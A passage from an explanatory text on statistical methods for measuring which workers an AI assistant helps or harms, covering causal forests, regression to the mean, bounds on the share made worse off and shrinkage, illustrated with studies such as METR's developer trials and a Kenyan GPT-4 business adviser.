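An evaluator who only wants to report a department's effect can avoid the problem by using the direct comparison within that department. In a randomised trial, averaging the scores from the previous section instead of the raw predictions also corrects this kind of error. The correction by Persson and colleagues is more useful when an organisation wants to keep using the individual predictions, for example to decide who gets an offer.

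### Predicted effects are not personal effects

In the four-person firm, the deployment could have opposite effects on two people with the same experience, and even a perfect forest would predict the same average effect for both. Imai separates the error in predicting a person's effect into the forest's error in estimating the conditional average and the variation in effects among people with the same characteristics. More data reduces only the forest's error.

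The number of negative predictions is therefore not the number of people harmed. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) studied a randomised programme that required unemployed people to meet a job coach. Selection for the programme raised later wages by an average of $1,153 a year among 23,549 claimants. A causal forest with six characteristics, including age and previous wage, predicted a positive wage effect for everyone, and the paper's summary concludes that all participants benefited.

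The results don't support that conclusion. Claimants of the same age, education and previous wage could have fared very differently, and some may have taken a worse job sooner than they otherwise would have. Even the average effect was uncertain, with a 95% interval from $166 to $2,141. Li and colleagues also trained a separate forest on each week's claimants, usually a few hundred people, and averaged the predictions across weeks. Forests trained on so few people can detect only large differences, so their predictions tend to stay close to the average.

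An experiment with pawnshop borrowers in Mexico City shows how much the two kinds of count can differ. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) found that compulsory monthly payments cut borrowers' costs by an average of 19%. Their causal forest predicted higher costs for only 1% of borrowers. But they could prove only that at least 28% of individual borrowers had lower costs, though the rest may have benefited too. Conditional effects can help narrow such a range, as a later section explains.

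### When people choose whether to use the AI

A causal forest compares people with similar recorded characteristics, so when people choose whether to use an AI tool, unrecorded differences such as motivation can still bias its estimates. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), a study of the euro, notes that the method "does not create exogenous variation where none exists". Exogenous variation is variation unrelated to people's own choices and circumstances.

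*Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied 52,251 people who played chess against bots on the free website Lichess. After a game, players can ask an AI to rate each move and show better ones. Players did this for 15% of games, and skilled players were more likely than others to do it after losing. The outcome was the accuracy of players' moves in later games, on a scale up to 100.

A causal forest estimated that each use of AI feedback raised accuracy by 0.037 points among players with above-average skill and 0.021 among the rest, with narrow confidence intervals that did not overlap. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that these figures don't account for self-selection, and the narrow intervals don't address that problem because they reflect only the amount of data. The estimates therefore only suggest that AI feedback helps everyone a little and widens the skill gap.

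Their other results suggest that self-selection matters a lot. In a regression that compared players with themselves over time, past feedback showed no average effect, even before any correction for motivation. Feedback on lost games appeared to raise accuracy by 0.05 points and feedback on won games to lower it by the same amount, but both effects disappeared after correcting for self-selection. That correction relied partly on when each player first used the feature, which is questionable because motivated players probably discover it sooner. The true effect may therefore not be exactly zero, but the forest's figures are poor evidence that the AI caused skilled players to improve more.

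Riedl and Bogert argue that the forest still describes how the skill gap grows in practice, whatever the cause. That is useful for forecasting the gap, but not for evaluating what the AI changed, because motivated players might have improved just as much with puzzles or books.

Randomising access solves most of this problem. The evaluator can then use the forest to estimate the effect of access for each type of person, including those who ignore the tool. Athey and colleagues extended the method to estimate the effect of use from a randomised offer. This extension requires the same conditions as the simpler calculation for the claims assistant, and the offer must change the behaviour of enough people of each type.

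## Comparing gains by prior skill

The most common claim about who benefits from AI assistants is that weaker workers gain more than stronger ones. An evaluator can test this without a causal forest, because the claim is already about one characteristic, skill. The hard part is measuring skill, because a careless measure can make weak performers appear to gain far more than strong ones from a tool that helps everyone equally.

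### From a skill score to a difference in gains

For the insurer's trial of its claims assistant, the procedure is:

1. Score every handler's skill from records that end before anyone has access.
2. Divide all the handlers into groups by score, such as halves or fifths, with the same cut-offs for handlers with and without access.
3. Within each group, subtract the average outcome without access from the average outcome with it.
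4. Subtract one group's effect from the other's, and test whether chance could explain the difference.

Step 3 alone is not enough to compare the groups, because an effect can be significant in one and not in the other without the two effects being reliably different. Suppose weaker handlers gain 4 claims a week and stronger ones gain 1.5, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the first gain is significant. But the difference is 2.5 claims with a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1, so the trial is only weak evidence that weaker handlers gain more.

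Sorting people into two or three groups also throws away information about how skilled each person is. A regression can use the whole score:

Y = a + bW + cS + dWS + error,

where W is 1 for people with access and 0 for the rest, and S is the skill score. The effect for someone with score S is b + dS, so a negative d means that weaker people gain more. The formula assumes a straight line, however, and would miss a tool that mainly helps people in the middle.

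Quantile treatment effects rank people by outcome rather than by prior skill, so the gain that Dang and Nguyen found near the 10th percentile of economics marks may not have gone to the students who were weakest before the course. Comparing by prior skill tracks those students wherever they end up in the later distribution, but a group's average can still hide opposite effects within the group, as in the four-person firm.

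### Regression to the mean

A person's output in a given month reflects luck as well as ability. The people with the lowest output are less able on average, but they have usually had bad luck too. Because luck changes from month to month, their output tends to rise towards the average the next month, while the output of the top performers tends to fall towards it, an effect called regression to the mean.

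Suppose a third of the insurer's handlers can settle 40 claims a week, a third can settle 50 and a third can settle 60. Each month, luck adds ten claims a week for half of each group and subtracts ten for the other half. After the first month, the insurer sorts everyone into thirds by score. The bottom third consists of the unlucky handlers from the 40-claim and 50-claim groups, who scored 35 on average although their average ability is 45. The insurer then gives a random half of all handlers an assistant that raises each user's output by exactly two claims a week.

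| Third, by first-month score | First month | Second month, without assistant | Second month, with assistant | Change among those with it | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 35 | 45 | 47 | +12 | +2 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 52 | +2 | +2 |
| Top | 65 | 55 | 57 | −8 | +2 |

An evaluator who looked only at handlers with the assistant would conclude that the weakest gained 12 claims and the strongest lost eight. In a regression of the change on the first-month score, the false slope is

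−(variance of luck) / (variance of ability + variance of luck).

Luck accounts for 60% of the variance in this example, so each extra claim in the first month predicts an apparent gain that is 0.6 claims smaller.

Comparing people with and without access inside each third removes the error, because both groups drift by the same amount. If there is no control group, the evaluator can take two separate measurements before the launch, using the first month to sort the handlers and the second as their baseline. The bottom third's baseline is then 45, and the gain to 47 is correct. This fails if luck carries over from one measurement to the next, as when a handler gets easy claims for a whole quarter. Averaging several months into a single score reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If luck were independent from month to month, averaging three months would reduce its share of the variance from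 60% to a third.

The skill score is just as noisy when the baseline is measured separately. Suppose the assistant adds six claims for the 40-claim handlers and two for the 50-claim handlers, but reduces the 60-claim handlers' output by two. The true difference in gains between the weakest and strongest handlers is eight claims. Because each third mixes two levels of ability, the bottom third gains four on average and the top third gains nothing, so the measured difference is only four. A noisy score can therefore exaggerate differences in gains when it is also used as the baseline, and understate them when the baseline is separate.

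### Noisy skill scores in two studies

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Accuracy, measured as agreement with a panel of five experts, averaged 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it.

To test whether weaker radiologists gained more from AI, Martin compared each radiologist's improvement on a patient with a skill score based on their unaided readings of all the other patients. If the score included that patient, a case the radiologist happened to misread without AI would both lower the score and increase the improvement.

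With this correction, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.34 percentage points less from AI, a borderline result (p = 0.052). The estimate doubled to 0.69 points (p = 0.005) when Martin also accounted for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with better calibration gained more. Both associations are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points.

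When Martin measured calibration in two other ways, the link with accuracy remained significant but the link with calibration did not. Neither link was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. For 35 of the 227 radiologists, the reading with AI was also a second look at the same X-ray, so familiarity may explain part of their improvement.

An experiment at Alibaba shows why the choice of baseline matters even when a company randomises access. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer-service workers, all with less than a year in the job, for four weeks from January 2024. A randomly chosen 2,895 could use an assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Unlike the Taobao agent described earlier, the assistant never talked to customers. Access cut the time taken to identify the problem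 by 7.9% on average and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It made no difference to how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

Ni and colleagues then sorted workers into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the trial.

| Fifth, by earlier ratings | Effect of access on identification time | Estimated effect of access on rating | Raw change in rating among workers with access |
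|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −6.4% | +0.81 | +0.80 |
| Second | −10.4% | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Third | −10.9% | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Fourth | −7.1% | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Top | −3.9% | −0.28 | −0.16 |

The large rating effects may partly reflect drift back toward the average, because the ratings used to sort workers into fifths also served as their baseline. The regression includes an effect for each worker and each day, but it lists no term for how each fifth would have drifted without the assistant. Its estimate for the bottom fifth is almost the same as the raw change, which suggests that it subtracts little or no drift. Some drift is very likely, because workers received only about 37 ratings each in the earlier period and single ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8. With that much variation, luck would typically move a worker's average by about 0.3 points. Comparing bottom-fifth workers with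 and without access would show how much of the 0.81 gain came from the assistant.

Separate evidence gives some support to the loss among top workers. Customers of the top fifth were 0.9 percentage points more likely to return within three days, and regression to the mean should have produced a matching improvement at the bottom, which didn't happen. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the best workers' routines, because those who used it spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly. That evidence is weaker than it looks because shorter absences went with higher ratings before the trial. Workers with unusually good ratings had therefore probably had unusually short absences too, and both would move back toward the average anyway.

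The identification times are safer to interpret, since the company didn't sort workers by speed. Every fifth of the workers became faster. The middle fifth appears to have gained most, but the effect in the bottom fifth doesn't differ significantly from the effect in any other fifth.

### Studies in which weaker workers gained more

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for narrowing. It studied 5,172 technical-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions from small American businesses. An assistant built on GPT-3 monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The firm introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 agents had access at some point.

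Access to the AI raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from a starting average of about two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents within their company each month on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, then averaged the ranks over three months. The bottom fifth resolved 0.5 more problems an hour, a gain of 36%. The top fifth showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

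Managers chose who got access and when, so these results come from a difference-in-differences analysis. Regression to the mean could also affect them, because the skill index partly reflects luck. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted the raw output of each third of agents. Output rose after access in all three, whereas pure regression to the mean would have lowered it in the top third. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could still explain part of the difference between the groups.

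The results by length of service avoid this problem, because months in the job are not a noisy measure of performance. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions an hour, and those with more than a year's service gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The regressions by experience controlled for skill, and those by skill controlled for experience, so each seems to matter separately.

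*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three randomized company trials of GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as programmers type, with 4,867 developers. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points. Less experienced developers gained more, but because even the average effect is imprecise, Cui and colleagues call the evidence on who gained only suggestive.

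Workers in one occupation have already passed the same hiring process, which limits how much their skills differ. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of people by recruiting 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. Each read an email from an imaginary boss, examined several documents, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The study compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course with people who had not.

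| | Less educated | More educated | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI on the task | 1.242 | 0.834 | |
| Task score without AI | | | 0.548 |
| Task score with AI | | | 0.139 |
| Later questions without AI, among those who had used it | | | 0.200 |

Cruces and colleagues found that AI closed three-quarters of the gap in task performance, measured in standard deviations, between more and less educated participants. Regression to the mean can't have produced this result, because education is a fixed characteristic that they recorded separately from the task.

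The last row comes from questions about the same business problem, which everyone answered straight afterwards without AI. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, so a small part of their gain remained. During outages at the support firm, agents who had worked with the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before using it, although outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

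### A business adviser that widened the gap

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, found the opposite in Kenya. In 2023, they gave 322 of 640 small-business owners access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. They surveyed the owners' profits and revenue three times before the launch and four times after, and split the owners at the median of their performance before the launch. Comparing owners with and without access within each half cancels any regression to the mean.

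The adviser had no detectable average effect, but weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse with it and stronger ones may have done over 15% better. Otis and colleagues corrected their four main p-values for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among significant results. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank.

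| Effect | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | below 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Difference between the halves | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.32 |

For the stronger half, for example, the calculation is 0.07 × 4/3 = 0.09. After the correction, weaker businesses still show a loss and the gap still widens, but the gain among stronger businesses is less certain.

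Otis and colleagues also tested whether the effect differed by gender or by previous use of ChatGPT, and found no significant difference. After correcting for all three comparisons, the p-value for the difference by earlier performance was 0.03, so that difference doesn't seem to be a chance result of testing many subgroups.

### Why gaps narrow in some deployments and widen in others

A ceiling on the score may partly explain why less skilled people gain more. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time can improve by at most five points, while one who is right 85% of the time can improve by up to 15. Tests and five-point ratings also have a maximum score. An evaluator can check how many people in each group reach the maximum, or add harder questions. In Argentina, scores with AI remained well spread out, so the gap didn't narrow because people were generally reaching the top score. In the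 support firm, problems resolved per hour had no maximum, yet the best agents still didn't gain. A ceiling also can't explain why anyone would do worse.

In some deployments, skill groups differ in how often they use the tool, and this affects their gains. At Alibaba, the bottom fifth of workers used the assistant's suggestions in 39.3% of chats and the top fifth in 18.3%. The bottom fifth also gained more from access (6.4% against 3.9%). Ni and colleagues then estimated the effect of using suggestions in every chat, for workers who used them because they had been given access. Identification time would fall by similar amounts in the bottom fifth (15.5%) and the top fifth (16.7%), and by 37% in the middle. The bottom fifth therefore seems to have gained more from access than the top fifth because it used the tool more.

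Differences in take-up explain less in other studies. Support agents of different skill followed the suggestions at similar rates, and stronger and weaker owners in Kenya asked similar numbers of questions. Among the software developers, however, the less experienced were more likely to adopt Copilot, which would widen their advantage in any comparison based on access alone.

The type of task is a more promising explanation. Support questions recur, and the firm's assistant was trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents. Novices could pick up these agents' methods from the assistant, but the best agents had little to learn from it. Running a business involves more open-ended problems, and advice that suits one shop may hurt another.

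The broad type of work can't fully explain who gains most, because studies of the same occupation disagree. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers, the reverse of what the Copilot trials found. They also cite a university debating competition in which stronger debaters gained more.

Gaps may also widen when users have to separate good advice from bad. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that both groups in the Kenyan study asked similar questions and received similar advice. Weaker owners more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. The support firm's tool,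 by contrast, made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic, so its users had less screening to do.

This fits the Kenyan results well, but the owners chose which advice to follow, so the comparison is not itself an experiment. The researchers have also changed their explanation since a February 2024 draft, which attributed the losses to weaker owners asking about harder problems.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 179 students, most of them engineers, spent three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some used only the free version of ChatGPT, and others used anything except language models. ChatGPT raised test scores on average. Skill at prompting the AI and checking its answers predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Students with little prompting and checking skill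 gained little or even scored lower. The students rated this skill themselves, so the measure is rough. Giving some beginners a map of the topics to study reduced the spread of results.

Alibaba's records give less support to the screening explanation. Workers in the top fifth used 19.7% of suggestions that matched the final category of the customer's problem and 15.5% of those that didn't. The figures for the bottom fifth were 40.4% and 37.0%. The best workers were only slightly more selective, although a matching category is a crude sign of good advice. A direct test would randomise the screening, for example by having an expert remove poor suggestions for a random half of users. If screening is the cause, the gap between more and less skilled users should narrow in that half.

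These results all come from particular generations of AI. The support firm's assistant dates from GPT-3, the Copilot trials from 2022 and 2023, and the Kenyan adviser from GPT-4. The Argentine experiment used a newer model, GPT-4.1, and added participants with a wider range of education and a planned test without AI. A better model should give fewer harmful suggestions, which would help people who are bad at spotting them, but skilled people might also stop checking its output. Cruces and colleagues point to a theoretical model in which inequality can switch between rising and falling as AI becomes more capable. An organisation that replaces its assistant with a much stronger one therefore has reason to repeat the comparison, using new skill scores collected before the change.

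## Bounding how many people are made worse off

Even a perfect trial of the insurer's claims assistant, with so many handlers that chance no longer mattered, wouldn't show how many handlers the assistant made worse off.

For example, suppose five people would have outcomes of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 without a system, and 4, 5, 6, 9 and 11 with it. The mean rises from 6 to 7 and no quantile falls. But the data don't show which new outcome belongs to the person who would have had a 2. The table gives three pairings that fit the data equally well, with each person's effect in brackets.

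| Outcome without the system | With it, if nobody loses | With it, if three people lose | With it, if one person loses heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 (+2) | 11 (+9) | 5 (+3) |
| 4 | 5 (+1) | 4 (0) | 6 (+2) |
| 6 | 6 (0) | 5 (−1) | 9 (+3) |
| 8 | 9 (+1) | 6 (−2) | 11 (+3) |
| 10 | 11 (+1) | 9 (−1) | 4 (−6) |

Anywhere from none to three of the five people may be worse off. No more than three can be, because the lowest outcome with the system is 4, so the people who would have had 2 or 4 without it can't end up lower. The number of people who lose is also a poor guide to how much they lose. In the last column, one person loses six, while the three losers in the column before it lose four in total.

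### Bounds for yes/no outcomes

When the outcome is either success or failure, the system makes a person worse off if they would succeed without it but fail with it. A trial measures the share of people who succeed without the system and the share who fail with it, but not the share who would do both.

The Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, named after the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding, limit how much two such groups can overlap. If 70% of people have one feature and 60% have another, at least 30% must have both and at most 60% can. Let p₀ be the success rate without the system and p₁ the success rate with it. The two features are then succeeding without it (p₀) and failing with it (1 − p₁), which gives

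max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ fraction made worse off ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997) used these inequalities to evaluate training programmes, and Fan and Park (2010) developed statistical methods for bounding the distribution of individual effects. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus calculates both limits within each group of people who share the same recorded characteristics, then averages each limit over the population. Kallus proves that the data cannot support a narrower range without further assumptions.

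Suppose half of a firm's staff are novices and half are experts.

| | Success without the system | Success with it | Fewest worse off | Most worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Experts | 90% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Everyone, averaging the two groups | 70% | 75% | 5% | 25% |
| Everyone, ignoring the groups | 70% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

An evaluator who looked only at staff as a whole could not rule out that the system harmed nobody. But the experts' success rate fell by ten points, so at least 10% of experts, or 5% of all staff, must have been made worse off. Overall success rose by five points, so the share of staff who gained must exceed the share made worse off by five points, which means between 10% and 30% of staff gained.

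If the firm gave the system only to novices, overall success would rise to 80%, and the fraction made worse off would be between 0 and 15%. Offering the system only to groups that gain on average always brings the lower limit to zero, but some novices may still be made worse off.

Sampling error in real trials can produce false proof of harm. Suppose a system raises success from 70% to 75% in every one of 20 groups, and each group has 50 people with access and 50 without. By chance, about six of the groups would show a lower success rate among people with access. Adding up these apparent losses would give a lower limit of about 1.6% on the share of people made worse off, when the correct limit is zero. Kallus's method uses part of the data to identify the people who seem to lose on average, and the rest to measure what happened to them. If it identifies the wrong people, the lower limit tends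 to be too low rather than too high.

### Outcomes with more than two values

For outcomes such as earnings or claims settled, the limits come from the gaps between the two cumulative curves. Kallus derives them from a theorem that G. D. Makarov published in 1982.

In the insurer's trial, 14% of handlers with access settled 30 claims or fewer, compared with 10% of those without. Access must therefore have moved at least 4% of handlers from above 30 claims to 30 or below. 66% of handlers with access settled 60 claims or fewer, compared with 77% of those without, so access must have moved at least 11% above 60. These handlers gained, so at most 89% could have lost. The fraction made worse off is between 4% and 89%.

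A pairing near the top of that range would be strange, with most handlers doing slightly worse and a few moving from the bottom to the top, but the data don't rule it out. Part of the problem is that a loss of one claim counts as much as a loss of 30. The same theorem also bounds the share of people who lose more than a chosen amount, such as five claims a week, which is usually more relevant to a decision.

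### The average effect on the worst-affected share

Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, studies how large the losses are rather than how many people lose. The measure is the average effect among the people with the lowest individual effects, such as the lowest 10%. Investors use the same calculation, called conditional value at risk, to describe their worst losses. In the five-person example, the worst-affected fifth is one person, whose effect could be anything from zero to a loss of six.

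Conditional average effects bound this measure. An evaluator can sort people by the effect predicted from their characteristics and measure the average effect among the lowest 10%. The 10% who were actually hit hardest must have an average effect at least as low, because no other group of that size has a lower one. A poor prediction model selects the wrong people and makes the loss look smaller, but the bound still holds. In the example of novices and experts, the experts made up half the staff and lost ten points on average, so the worst-affected half lost an average of at least ten points.

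How much worse the true figure could be depends on how much the system's effect varies among people with the same characteristics. Suppose handlers' weekly output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 claims, and the assistant moves the whole curve up by two claims. The share of handlers made worse off then depends on the correlation between a handler's output with the assistant and without it.

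| Correlation between the two outcomes | Fraction worse off | Average effect on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | +2 claims |
| 0.9 | 33% | −6 claims |
| 0.5 | 42% | −16 claims |
| 0 | 44% | −23 claims |

The trial data would look the same in every row. Baseline data explain some of the variation between handlers, which leaves less unexplained variation that could hide large individual losses. An evaluator can then repeat the calculation for several assumed correlations.

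For yes/no outcomes, the measure adds little to the average effect and the fraction made worse off. Everyone made worse off loses the same amount, so those two numbers already determine its value.

### Changing job counsellors in France

Kallus applied both methods to a large French experiment by Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand. The experiment randomly offered unemployed people the standard public service, intensive counselling run by a public agency, or similar counselling run by private firms. Some people refused the intensive counselling, so the results measure the effect of being offered it rather than receiving it. The outcome was whether a person had found work within six months.

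In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus imagines replacing the private counselling with the public version. The average gain would be 1.22 percentage points (90% interval: −0.35 to 2.8). A policymaker might consider the change harmless, particularly if the public version were cheaper.

The recorded characteristics included age, education, work experience, target salary, region and reason for unemployment. Kallus used them to rank people by predicted effect, and found with 90% confidence that a group making up about 56% of job seekers would lose on average. An analysis with only four characteristics (age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region) found no significant loss in any part of the population, so an evaluator with few recorded characteristics could easily have missed the harm.

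The 56% is the share of people in a group whose average effect is negative, and many of them would have the same result either way. The gain of 1.22 percentage points was a 4.9% increase, which implies that about 25% of people found work with private counselling. Only those people could miss out on a job because of the switch, so the fraction made worse off can't be much above a quarter.

*What's the Harm?* estimates the limits on that fraction directly. Without using people's characteristics, the lower limit was zero for switching from private to public counselling and for switching from the standard service to either kind of intensive counselling. With characteristics, all three lower limits were above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Kallus concludes that each change must have harmed somebody, although the characteristics narrowed the ranges only somewhat. The data can't identify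 who was harmed, but the group with negative predicted effects is a sensible place to start looking.

### What narrows the range

For yes/no outcomes, the distance between the two limits within each type of person is the smallest of p₀, 1 − p₀, p₁ and 1 − p₁. The evaluator then averages this distance over the population. It is 30 points for the novices and 10 for the experts, which gives the 20 points between 5% and 25%. The average distance is zero only if, for every type of person, the outcome is certain either with the system or without it.

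Baseline data are therefore most useful when they predict success, even if they don't predict who gains. Suppose a test divides the novices into two halves. Success rises from 10% to 50% in one half and stays at 90% in the other, so the novices' average still rises from 50% to 70%. At most 10% of each half can have lost, so the upper bound for all novices falls from 30% to 10%. The range for the whole firm narrows from 5–25% to 5–15%. In a simulation by Kallus, the range was 0–50% when the baseline characteristics predicted nothing, and it narrowed to a single value of 25% when they fully predicted outcomes.

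A second outcome can also help. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) describes earlier work that used one to tighten the limits.

Assumptions narrow the range faster than data do, but the answer is then only as good as the assumption. Under rank invariance, the five-person deployment harms nobody, and the insurer's assistant harms 25% of handlers because the quantiles fall below the 25th percentile and rise above it. The trial provides no direct evidence for rank invariance, although 25% is much easier to report than a range from 4% to 89%. Some researchers assume that a programme never harms anyone, which sets the share harmed to zero before they look at the data.

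Managers who want to reduce harm also need to know how it happens. Yan and colleagues extend the limits to separate direct harm from harm through an intermediate step. A claims assistant might hurt a handler directly by giving bad advice, or indirectly if managers respond by giving harder claims to the handlers who use it.

### Randomising tasks within each person

An evaluator can learn more about individuals by observing each person many times. If a coin toss decides whether a developer may use AI on each task, the developer's tasks form a small experiment. The difference between the developer's average times with and without access to AI estimates how much that access changes their time per task on average. The effect on any single task remains unknown, because the developer can do it for the first time only once, either with access to AI or without it.

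The design suits work that consists of many separate tasks. It fails if using AI on one task changes how a person performs on the next, for example by teaching them something or by letting their skills fade.

METR randomised tasks in this way in its early-2025 experiment with open-source developers, described earlier (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take without AI. METR adjusted for these estimates because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder.

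The average slowdown was 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Asking people whether a tool has made them worse off is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether it has. METR (2026) calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, since respondents struggle with complex quantitative questions.

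### How many developers did AI slow down?

Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed 12 of the 16 developers (75%). This is not a reliable count of the people made worse off, because each developer did only between 2 and 28 tasks. The overall margin of error implies a standard error of roughly 30 percentage points for a typical developer's estimate. Even if AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, noise of that size would have made about five of the 16 look faster. The split of 12 and 4 could therefore reflect real differences between developers or none at all.

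Shrinkage reduces the noise by pulling each person's estimate towards the average:

shrunken estimate = average + w × (own estimate − average),

w = V / (V + SE²),

where V is the variance of the true effects across people and SE is the standard error of the person's own estimate. Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 15 points and each estimate has a standard error of 30. Then w = 225 / (225 + 900) = 0.2. If the average is a 19% slowdown and a developer appears to be 31% faster, the shrunken estimate is 19 + 0.2 × (−31 − 19) = +9. The best guess is that AI slowed this developer too.

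*Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon teaching exercise built on METR's data, suggests a hierarchical model because each developer supplied several tasks. This model estimates the average and V together and automatically shrinks each developer's estimate toward the average.

Shrunken estimates are better guesses about individuals, but counting how many of them show harm gives the wrong share of people harmed. If the true effects in the example follow a bell curve, the three possible counts differ widely.

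| Basis of the count | Developers who are faster with AI |
|---|---|
| True effects | 10% |
| Separate estimates | 29% |
| Shrunken estimates | less than 1% |

Noise spreads the separate estimates too widely, and shrinkage pulls them too close to the average. An evaluator should instead calculate the share of people made worse off from the model's estimates of the average and V, and report an interval for it. With only 16 developers, that interval would be wide.

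METR's second experiment was larger, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. But developers still averaged only about 14 tasks each, so the individual estimates were hardly more precise. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) fitted a model that let the effect of AI vary between developers. The average estimated speed-up was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. TFD didn't calculate margins of error, so the analysis doesn't establish how much the effect varied between developers or whether AI slowed any of them.

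TFD also found a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on other tasks. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it gave a larger difference, so this comparison is weak evidence.

Selection bias limits any count of developers made worse off in the second experiment even more than noise does. The people and tasks that AI helped most were probably missing, so the share of developers who appeared to lose would be too high. Developers also had trouble reporting how long a task took because, according to METR, they often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

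Shrinkage can also apply to a whole study. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what similar trials might have found with other developers and projects, assuming that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Its 95% range runs from a 55% reduction in task time to a 193% increase, and it puts the probability that the average effect was a slowdown at between 66% and 79%. A single study can't show how much results vary between studies, so the width of that range comes largely from the variation assumed from other fields. The calculation is still a good reason not to apply one trial's count of people made worse off to other workplaces.

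### Should harm that nobody can count affect the decision?

Some economists think evaluators should compare the two distributions and ignore the pairings. Kallus quotes Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, who write that a policy "choice should be governed by preferences of the policymaker over these distributions". By that standard the five-person deployment is easy to approve, because every quantile stays the same or rises. A person would also choose it if they didn't know which of the five they would be. If pairings mattered, two evaluators with identical data could reach opposite decisions by assuming different pairings.

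The fraction of people made worse off is harder to defend as a guide when outcomes depend on luck. If each person's success at a job depends on one coin toss with the system and a separate one without it, the system changes nobody's chances, yet a quarter of people would succeed without it and fail with it. Kallus uses the same figures to show that a zero average effect can hide harm to a quarter of the population. Whether the people in the coin-toss example were harmed depends on whether harm means a worse result or worse odds.

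Kallus objects that Imbens and Wooldridge treat the decision as a policymaker's choice between two lotteries, when the concern is fairness to the people affected. A worker who falls from 10 to 4 doesn't benefit when a colleague rises from 8 to 11. A worker can be made worse off even when the new distribution is better at every point, and comparing the two distributions then won't reveal the loss.

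The objection matters most when particular people already have something to lose, such as current staff whose bonuses depend on output, and less for a service whose future users have no earlier result to protect. The 5% lower limit in the firm with novices and experts holds under every pairing, and the experts' odds of success fell, so it counts as harm on either definition. The 25% upper limit is the largest share the data can't rule out. It may justify collecting better baseline data before a full rollout, but it isn't evidence that a quarter of the staff were made worse off.

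An employer who lets people turn the system off protects only those who can tell that it is hurting them. After METR's first experiment, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps because it made the work easier or because they still thought it made them faster.

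## Systems that decide about people

A loan applicant can't turn off a lender's scoring model, and an arrested person can't choose whether the judge sees a risk score. In lending, bail, hiring, child protection and medical screening, officials and professionals use the system, but the people they decide about gain or lose from it.

### Effects that depend on someone else's decision

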